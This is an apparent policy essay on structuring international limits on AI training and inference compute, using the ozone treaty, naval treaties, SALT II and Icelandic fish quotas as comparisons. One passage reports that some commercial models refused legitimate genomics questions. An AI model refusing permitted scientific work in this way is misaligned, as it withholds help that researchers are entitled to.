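*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. The country under inspection declares what its chips are doing. Network taps collect data from the connections between machines, and other computers repeat declared work to check that the chips did it. Each country supplies computers that it trusts for this purpose. These computers compare their results and share them in a controlled way, so that neither side has to trust the other's claims or reveal all its secrets.

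Repeating a computation can help inspectors tell training from inference, because training changes a model's parameters and ordinary inference doesn't. Large training runs also usually require many chips to exchange updates constantly, while chips that serve customers can work in smaller, separate groups. But repeating an inference computation shows only that the model produced a particular answer, not whether someone will later train on it.

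If a country had to declare every training run, inspectors could examine the training data, find the parts that a model had written, and estimate how much computing it took to produce them. This would be much easier under a treaty that limits training runs, such as MIRI's draft, than under one that limits all research. Experiments that never lead to a finished model might leave no training data to examine, and inspectors cannot tell whether a project was mainly about safety by repeating its calculations.

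Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that governments could use. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and ways of getting information from staff, such as protecting whistleblowers. But many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against people trying to defeat them.

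*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily, concludes that the technical tools still weren't ready at the end of 2026. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably require countries to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown. Better tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work. If that is right, rival countries could enforce a shutdown well before they could enforce separate limits on training and inference.

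### Ozone chemicals that count differently by purpose

The ozone treaty also has exemptions that depend on how a chemical is used. It exempts feedstocks, which are raw materials for other chemicals, and methyl bromide used in quarantine or pre-shipment treatment. A chemical test can't show whether these exemptions apply. Methyl bromide counts toward a country's limit if a farmer uses it to kill pests in soil before planting strawberries, but not if an exporter uses it to treat logs because the importing country requires it.

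Countries handle these cases with definitions and records. The treaty's members define pre-shipment treatment as treatment that meets official requirements and takes place within 21 days before export. They must also report how much methyl bromide they use for quarantine and pre-shipment each year. Inspectors can check the official requirement and the shipping date rather than relying only on the user's word.

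Feedstock use can also leave physical evidence. Factories turn HCFC-22 into tetrafluoroethylene, the chemical used to make Teflon. If no material were lost, 173 tonnes of HCFC-22 would make 100 tonnes of tetrafluoroethylene, so inspectors can compare what went into a factory with what came out. AI research has no fixed ratio between computing and results, because the same amount of computing might produce a much better training method or nothing.

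Serving customers is the AI use that most resembles these cases, because someone outside the company receives the answer and often pays for it. Auditors could compare a company's records with its bills, at least for paying customers. For an internal experiment, there would be no outsider they could ask whether it improved safety or capability. Inspectors should therefore find it easier to distinguish customer use from research than safety research from capability research, although training on customers' conversations blurs the line between customer use and research.

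Ozone inspectors can also check the total independently by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Inspectors can check large data centres in a similar way, using electricity records and satellite images, but these reveal little about what the computing is for.

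Exemptions matter more as a limit gets tighter. The limit on methyl bromide is now zero apart from exemptions, and quarantine and pre-shipment treatments make up most of the world's remaining fumigation with it. Larsen and Dean's example would have the same problem. Before the company moves its computing, active uses outside the capabilities category take 27% of the total. If a twentieth of that were really capabilities work, the true amount of capabilities work would be only about 2% higher than reported. After the move, those other uses take 73%, and the same error rate would make the true amount about 18% higher than reported.

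## Does specialised computing need its own limit?

Negotiators could also divide computing by field, such as biology or weather forecasting. The models that cause concern in a specialised field may use so little computing that a general limit would hardly affect them. Biology is the main example, because a model that helps researchers design medicines might also help someone cause harm. The US government once set a separate computing threshold for biology.

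### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers above either threshold had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of safety tests, but they could still train models of any size (Federal Register, 2023).

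The order classified a model as biological based only on its data and the size of its training run, regardless of its purpose or abilities. A model for designing cancer drugs therefore faced the same threshold as a model of viruses. The category also covered only models trained on sequences. Pannu (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, defines biological AI models more broadly, including those trained on images or on the structure and function of molecules. A model trained mainly on microscope images of cells would fit Pannu's definition but not the order's.

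The order set a separate per-run threshold for biological models and allowed no exchange between categories. A company that cancelled a large language model still had to report any protein model it trained above the biological threshold. Like other per-run thresholds, this one did not limit the number of runs.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules that kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey" (Federal Register, 2024). Rules or proposals that keep a lower computing threshold for biology are hard to find after the order was revoked in January 2025. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (October 2025) uses only one threshold, 10²⁶ operations. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, none of the four treaty proposals that set numbers has a separate ceiling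 for biology.

US policy has instead focused on laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern. A second policy, from November, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the order. A bill introduced in February would require all suppliers to make these checks. However, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes doubts about whether current screening methods can keep up with AI design tools.

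### A thousand small runs

The order's two thresholds show why a pooled limit would do little about biology:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²³ = 1,000

If an aggregate cap counted every operation equally, a developer who gave up one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a thousand biology models of 10²³ FLOP each. Shortening the large run by only 1% would free 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for ten of them.

The biology runs would also be too small to detect within the measurement error. Even at the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope for, the uncertainty in a single 10²⁶ run equals the computing used by 60 biology runs.

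Negotiators could try to solve this by counting each biological operation as a thousand. A biology run of 10²³ would then use as much of the cap as a general run of 10²⁶. But the order's thresholds only marked where the government wanted companies to start reporting, so they don't show that a biological operation is a thousand times as dangerous as any other. Even with this weighting, a company could give up a language model to train another biology model.

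A separate category could reach different developers, too. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 1.4% of the specialised models have documented safeguards, compared with 95% of the leading general language models. A government that watched only the largest AI companies would miss most of the developers who report no safeguards, though many of their models may need none.

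The separate limit would be hard to enforce, because a cluster small enough to hide in a shipping container could do the training. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in about 29 days.

### How large biology models are

The biology models whose training computing Epoch AI could find or estimate used from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs were about a hundredth the size of frontier runs. One of the largest is EDEN, a family of DNA models for developing gene therapies. Its developer, the biotechnology company Basecamp Research, announced in January 2026 that training the biggest version took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 20 times the order's biological threshold and about a fiftieth of its general threshold.

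The gap could close within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 6-fold. If the computing used for EDEN's successors grew 3.7-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three years, and the general threshold would then cover them. It would take about two years at 6-fold growth and nearly six at 2-fold.

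A limit on computing is useful only if models trained with more of it tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler make this their main test for thresholds in any field, and are unsure whether biological models meet it. They distinguish specialised tools, such as those that predict a protein's shape, from language models trained on biological sequences. They think data quality matters much more for the specialised tools than for general models. These tools also need so little computing that a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to very many developers.

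Recent results support their doubts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one with 40 billion. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model of GPN-Star's size would therefore have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, more than eight times as many as EDEN was trained on. A regulator using the order's threshold could easily receive reports on the larger model but none on GPN-Star, which performed better.

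However, *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes how EDEN works, derives scaling laws for DNA models. These formulas relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing, and the paper's versions also account for data quality. Computing may therefore be a reasonable guide for large DNA language models but a poor one for small specialised tools. Epoch AI still considers data, not computing, the main constraint on biological AI as a whole, so rules about who can train on the most sensitive data might work better than any limit on FLOP.

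### Biology inside general models

A separate basket for biology models would also leave out the general models that have learned biology. Pannu cites the ABC-Bench test, on which the best language models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as running laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments. Leading models did worse on BixBench, which tests whether AI agents can analyse real biological data, and Stanford HAI puts their accuracy there at roughly 17%. Both results are from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current models can do.

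*Hugging Face 开源 Carbon‑X* (杨, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, from November 2026. Carbon-X, an open model that answers questions in ordinary language about pieces of DNA, averaged 66.7% on five DNA tests, while OpenAI's general model GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 67.5%. Carbon-X cost about 1/1,800 as much to run per question. Some commercial models refused legitimate genomics questions, which lowered their scores, so general models may be better at genomics than the tests suggest. A limit on specialised biology models would not have covered GPT-6.1 Sol, and probably would not have covered Carbon-X either.

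Carbon-X would have escaped the order's biological threshold because its developers started with a general language model, Qwen3-14B, and trained it further on 300 billion tokens of DNA, biology papers and ordinary text. By the same rule of thumb, the further training took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Counting Qwen3's original training would raise the total but make DNA a smaller share of the data. The model's page, Hugging Face's *Carbon-X*, lists it under text generation, with tags for both DNA and conversation.

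Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified this gap while the order was in force. It gives the example of Galactica, a language model for science whose developers used more than 10²³ operations and included protein and gene databases in its training data. Most of the data was something else, so the model probably didn't fall into the biological category. The word "primarily" made the difference in several cases:

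| Model | Training data | Training computing | In the order's biological category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | DNA | 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, if the order were still in force |
| Galactica-120B (2022) | Mostly text, some biology | Over 10²³ FLOP | Probably not |
| Carbon-X (2026) | DNA and text, added to a language model | About 2.5 × 10²² FLOP added | Probably not |

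Much larger models could fall into the same gap. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on data that is 49% biological sequences and 51% text. If the computing is divided in the same proportion, about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes to biology. That is 440 times the biological threshold, but neither rule would require the developer to report the model.

Regulators could close this gap by counting only the biological part of each training run. They would then need to inspect the data and decide whether a biology textbook counts. A textbook isn't sequence data, but general models have learned much of their biology from text.

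### Medical research under a biological limit

Nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's survey are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, both of which are central to finding new drugs. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released open protein models that researchers can use to design molecules for treatments. EDEN is also meant for medicine. A low threshold based on biological data would cover much of this work, because no one can tell from the data what a researcher intends to make.

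How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Filing a report would take a university team some time, but a ban above 10²³ FLOP would have stopped EDEN. The order's low threshold was easier to justify because it only triggered a reporting requirement. Negotiators who turned it into a ban would need much better evidence that larger biology models are more dangerous, and would have to weigh that danger against the treatments the ban might delay.

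### Exempting low-risk fields

A separate category can also loosen a limit. MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Weather forecasting and astronomy are other likely candidates for exemption. Surya, a model that predicts space weather from observations of the Sun, has only 366 million parameters, according to Stanford HAI.

If an agreement exempted a thousand scientific runs of up to 10²³ FLOP each, it would leave out no more computing than one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Exemptions with a size ceiling would therefore only slightly weaken the agreement's control over frontier models, and they would spare many small laboratories paperwork.

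A test based on the majority of the data also works better for an exemption than for a stricter limit. A developer could take a biology model of 10²³ FLOP out of the strict category by adding slightly more text than biological data, which would use about another 10²³ FLOP. This would cost a large company almost nothing, and the text might improve the model. But a developer trying to pass off a language model of 10²⁶ FLOP as a weather model would have to add more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training on weather data, and a size ceiling would rule that out anyway.

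The same project could qualify for both looser and stricter treatment. A large protein model for designing drugs is medical technology, which MIRI's draft might exempt, but it is also trained on biological sequences, which the 2023 order treated more strictly. A list of fields can't settle such a case, so someone would have to look at the particular project.

The ozone treaty's members used both pooled and separate limits. They gave halons a group of their own because small amounts do a lot of damage, and a strict category for biology models would have a similar purpose. But a biology model can't be identified by anything as fixed as a halon's chemistry, and its danger depends on its data and on who uses it.

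The members allowed essential-use exemptions for uses they couldn't yet do without. Under a 1992 decision, a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. The country requesting the exemption also had to show that existing stocks and recycled material couldn't meet the need. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. The members approved a specific amount of CFCs for inhalers each year while manufacturers switched to other propellants.

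They therefore exempted quantities for particular uses rather than all of medicine. An AI regulator could do the same by approving a fixed amount of computing for a drug-design project after asking whether a smaller or existing model would be enough. The need would be harder to judge than it was for inhalers, because a manufacturer could estimate how much CFC it needed to fill a million inhalers, but a research team often can't know how much computing it needs until it has trained the model.

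## Designs that allow limited exchange between baskets

Negotiators can also combine pooled and separate limits. They can set separate limits and let each country or company move a small amount between them, or set an overall limit with lower limits on categories within it. Governments have tried such designs for warships, nuclear missiles and fish.

### Total tonnage or limits by ship type

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but not of smaller warships. When governments met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits, France wanted a single limit on each navy's total tonnage. Its delegate wanted France to stay free to divide its smaller ships among types according to its needs, the Manawatu Times reported in *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927). Britain and Japan wanted a limit for each type. Sweden suggested a total for every navy,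 plus limits by type for the great powers.

Britain objected that a ton of one ship could be much more threatening than a ton of another. A navy that gave up one 10,000-ton cruiser could build five 2,000-ton submarines without changing its total. The Spectator (1927) predicted that Britain would probably have too few ships to police its empire under the French plan, while France could build a much larger fleet of submarines and destroyers. The British delegate, Lord Cecil, feared a race to build more powerful ships, according to *Geneva Discussions*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive.

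In 1928 Britain and France agreed on a draft that limited warships by type. *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State* described it to the US government. The draft limited cruisers with guns of more than 6 inches and submarines of more than 600 tons, but not cruisers with smaller guns or smaller submarines. A navy that reached its cruiser limit could therefore have kept building cruisers with 6-inch guns. The draft never became a treaty.

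France tried again when the London Naval Conference opened in January 1930. Its new plan set a total for each navy and a figure for each type of ship, and let a navy move perhaps 10% from one type to another, according to Papers Past's *Naval Limitation*. The navy would have to give notice and make an equal cut elsewhere.

Britain replied with a narrower plan. Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* reports that a navy could have moved a limited amount of tonnage from large cruisers to small cruisers and destroyers, but none into large cruisers. It could have moved tonnage freely between small cruisers and destroyers. Battleships and aircraft carriers would have stayed separate. The report called a ton of submarines and a ton of cruisers "obviously not interchangeable units".

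It also described a practical problem for smaller navies. A country with three 10,000-ton cruisers couldn't use permission to transfer 10% of their tonnage, because 3,000 tons is less than one ship. Later that year Britain agreed that navies of up to 100,000 tons could move tonnage freely among surface ships, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930). Computing is easier to divide, but an AI agreement could make a similar exception for small companies, whose research would stay small even if they used all their chips for it.

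### The London Naval Treaty's 10% rule

The conference's April 1930 treaty kept the British idea of separate types and the French figure of 10%. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets separate limits for heavy cruisers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. These limits applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. Article 17 let them transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the receiving type's limit. It did not allow transfers involving submarines or heavy cruisers, which had guns of more than 6.1 inches.

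The United States could use the rule in either direction:

| Type of ship | Limit (tons) | After the largest transfer to destroyers | After the largest transfer to light cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 128,500 | 157,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 165,000 | 135,650 |
| Total | 293,500 | 293,500 | 293,500 |

Article 18 set a different rate for heavy cruisers. The United States could have 18 of them, at about 10,000 tons each. For each of the last three it chose not to build, it could have 15,166 tons of light cruisers. It could not trade light cruisers for extra heavy ones.

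If the United States gave up all three heavy cruisers, its cruiser limit would rise from 323,500 tons to 338,998, almost the British limit of 339,000. The negotiators therefore probably chose the rate to give the two navies equal cruiser tonnage, not to reflect how many tons of light cruiser matched a heavy one in battle. Governments could similarly bargain over a rate for computing, especially as they have no physical measurement like an ODP to start from.

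The United States apparently used Article 17 just before the limits expired. Nelson Evening Mail's *Over-Age Cruisers* (1936) repeated a report that the United States would keep an extra 19,000 tons of destroyers through a transfer from cruisers. This would bring its total to 209,000 tons, compared with Britain's 190,000. But 10% of the original limit was only 15,000 tons, less than the reported transfer.

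The figures make sense if the destroyer limit had already risen to 190,000 tons. Article 21, the escape clause, let a country raise its limits if shipbuilding by countries outside the agreement threatened its security, and the other members could then make proportionate increases. *Retention of naval tonnage*, a set of US diplomatic papers from the Office of the Historian, covers ships that the three countries kept under Articles 17 and 21 that year. If this explanation is right, the escape clause added 40,000 tons and the transfer rule only 19,000. A cap on transfers can't keep the total down if governments can easily raise the limits themselves.

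### SALT II's ceilings within ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union used the other design in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that they signed in June 1979. It set an overall limit and three lower ceilings, each inside the one before. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the numbers for each country:

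| Ceiling | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | Launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles, and heavy bombers |
| 1,320 | Launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads |
| 820 | Land-based launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads |

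Ballistic missiles carried by aircraft also counted. Within each ceiling, a country could choose its own mix.

Suppose a country had reached every ceiling after 1981. It would have 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, 380 submarine launchers for them, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 other launchers and bombers. If it gave up 100 of the land-based multiple-warhead launchers, it could add 100 of any of the other types. If it gave up 100 of the 930 other launchers and bombers, it could not add any multiple-warhead launchers. Countries could therefore replace weapons under the tightest ceiling with other types, but not the reverse.

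This design needs no exchange rate. A launcher counted as one whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, so the overall limit alone would have let each country replace single-warhead missiles with much more destructive ones. The lower ceilings limited how many missiles each country could replace this way.

The treaty also had a simple rule for weapons that looked alike from outside. If a country had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. An AI agreement could count every cluster with the fast connections needed for large training runs as research computing. Inspectors would have less to check, but a company that used such a cluster to serve customers would use up part of its research limit.

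The treaty's overall limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers would have required cuts, although its lower ceilings left room for growth. In November 1978, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,284, according to data the two governments agreed on, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 34. But the Soviet Union could have added 244 land-based multiple-warhead launchers to the 576 it already had. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

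An AI agreement could let a company use 500 units of computing, with no more than 100 of them for research and no more than 40 of those 100 for large training runs. The company could use some of its research allowance to serve customers instead, but it couldn't exceed 100 units of research by serving fewer customers. Under separate limits of 100 for research and 400 for customers, any research allowance the company didn't want would go unused.

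### Iceland's cod equivalents

Iceland's fishing rules allow more exchange, at fixed rates. The government sets a yearly catch limit for each species and divides it into quotas. Boats often catch several species at once, so a crew with plenty of cod quota may catch haddock it has no quota for. Throwing the haddock back dead would waste it, so Iceland bans discarding and lets fishers convert quota from one species to another.

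In *Evaluating the benefits and risks of species-transformation provisions in multispecies IFQ fisheries*, Woods, Holland and Punt (2016) explain that the conversion rates, called cod equivalents, depend on each species' market price in the previous year. Their model gives cod a weight of 1, haddock 0.867 and lemon sole 1.117. A fisher with 100 tonnes of unused haddock quota therefore has 86.7 tonnes in cod equivalents, enough to land about 78 tonnes of lemon sole (86.7 ÷ 1.117).

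Iceland limits these exchanges in two main ways. Fishers can convert cod quota into quota for other species, but can't convert anything into cod quota. They also can't convert more than 1.5% of the total quota for all species, measured in cod equivalents, into any one species.

That second limit can still let catches far exceed the intended amount for species with small catch limits. Suppose the total quota is 400,000 tonnes in cod equivalents, so that 6,000 tonnes may go into one species. For a species with a weight of 1, that would add 6% to a catch limit of 100,000 tonnes but quadruple a limit of 2,000 tonnes. The London treaty avoided this problem by setting its ceiling at 10% of the tonnage allowed for the type of ship receiving the transfer. If AI negotiators set a transfer ceiling as a share of all computing, it could likewise allow transfers much larger than a small training limit.

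Cod equivalents are based on the price of a fish and don't account for how well its population can withstand more fishing, so a scarce species and an abundant one exchange tonne for tonne if their prices are the same. In an earlier model that Woods and colleagues summarise, fishers could choose exactly which species to catch and tried to maximise their annual earnings. Under those assumptions, conversion effectively removed the catch limits on some species.

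Actual catches were less alarming. *Catch-quota balancing mechanisms in the Icelandic multi-species demersal fishery* (Woods, Bouchard and colleagues, 2015) compared landings of 14 species from 2001 to 2013 with the legal limits and with scientists' advice. Landings exceeded the advice in 67% of cases, and consistently so for wolffish, haddock, monkfish and redfish. But politicians had often set the legal limits above the advice, and Woods and colleagues thought this might be a greater risk to the fish than conversion. In a 2016 paper, they described the biological effects of Iceland's flexible quota rules as apparently benign.

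Iceland's experience therefore shows how price-based weights could lead to overfishing, but not that they did. One likely reason is that real fishers can't choose their catch as precisely as those in the earlier model. A company that can move chips from serving customers to training within hours is more like the fishers in the model, so Iceland's record should give AI negotiators little reassurance.

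In *Can species transformation provisions help multi-species fisheries management systems adapt*, Woods, Holland and Punt (2015) also tested conversion rates, and the fines linked to them, that were 20% too high or too low. These errors changed the results only for haddock, and only when boats caught it together with cod. In this model, errors of 20% in the catch limits usually mattered more, changing average profits by up to 16%.

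### Moving a little inference to training

A similar rule for AI might limit a company to 100 units of training and 400 of inference a year, but let it add up to 10 units to training if it gives up two units of inference for each:

| Units added to training | Training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 5 | 105 | 390 | 495 |
| 10 | 110 | 380 | 490 |

The company would use the rule only if a unit of training was worth more to it than two units of inference. If a unit of training is worth $5 million to the company and a unit of its least valuable inference is worth $1 million, a full transfer gives it $50 million of training in exchange for $20 million of inference.

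The two-for-one rate protects against small mistakes about how dangerous training is. Suppose a unit of inference creates 1 unit of danger, a unit of training creates r, and the dangers add up. A full transfer then changes the total by

10r − 20

The transfer makes everyone slightly safer if training is less than twice as dangerous as inference, and does not change the risk if training is exactly twice as dangerous. The EPA took a much smaller deduction from trades between ozone-depleting chemicals for the same purpose.

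The 10-unit ceiling protects against large mistakes. Suppose negotiators use the same two-for-one rate in a pooled limit, so that each unit of training counts as two. The limit would be 2 × 100 + 400 = 600, and a company could use it all for inference or for 300 units of training. The table shows the danger if the true ratio turns out to be different:

| Danger of training relative to inference | Separate limits, fully used | After a full 10-unit transfer | Pooled limit, most dangerous mix |
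|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 490 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,480 | 3,000 |

If training is really ten times as dangerous, the limited transfer raises the danger by about 6%, while the pooled limit more than doubles it. The cap on transfers would also limit the harm if a new method made training more dangerous before negotiators could change the rate.

The ceiling works only if companies can't save unused transfers or sell them to each other. A company that saved its transfers for five years could add 50 units to training at once, and one that bought the allowances of nine others could add 100. The London treaty let each country move tonnage only within its own fleet, and an AI agreement could apply the same rule to companies.

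### What each side could still object to

Someone who prefers a pooled limit could object that inspectors would still have to sort training from inference, which pooling avoids, and would have to do it quite accurately. Even the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope for would be 30 units if it applied to all 500 units of computing, three times as much as the company may legally transfer. If it applied only to training, it would be 6 units. Companies that could cheat by that much undetected would have little reason to give up two units of inference for one of training.

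A small allowance would make honest mistakes easier to handle, though. If training on old customer conversations unexpectedly put a company 5 units over its training limit, it could give up 10 units of inference to cover the excess, and nobody would have to decide whether it had broken the agreement. Iceland allows conversion largely for this reason, since fishers can't know exactly what they will catch. The allowance would be less useful if companies routinely used it all for extra training, because they would have none left for surprises.

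Pooling would also save companies more money. In the example above, the company gains $30 million by transferring the maximum of 10 units, but it might want to transfer 100. Negotiators could raise the ceiling to allow more savings, but each additional unit would increase the damage from a wrong rate.

People who prefer separate limits could object to any exchange rate, since nobody knows how dangerous training is relative to inference. The ceiling answers much of this objection, unless danger rises suddenly at some point. If 105 units of training were enough to build a catastrophic model, giving up 10 units of inference would not make that model any safer. Negotiators would therefore have to treat the ceiling of 110 as the real limit on training. If they considered only 100 safe, they could set the ordinary limit at 90 and let companies get the last 10 by giving up inference.

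### How close AI proposals come

Several AI proposals resemble SALT II more than the London treaty. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on research puts a lower ceiling inside a company's total, although the total can grow. MIRI's draft treaty and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues combine limits on chip production with a ceiling on training runs. AI 2040: Plan A combines a cap on total computing with a ceiling on what models can do.

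None of these proposals appears to combine separate annual limits on training and inference with a fixed amount that a company could move between them, although someone may have suggested this elsewhere. The AI Futures Project would have the government, rather than companies, change the minimum shares in response to measurements of models' capabilities. Christoph would let developers trade permits for high-stakes training, and Bornstein and Bedi would let companies trade inference allowances. Both schemes would move computing between companies within one basket, much as the ozone treaty lets countries transfer production limits within one group of chemicals.
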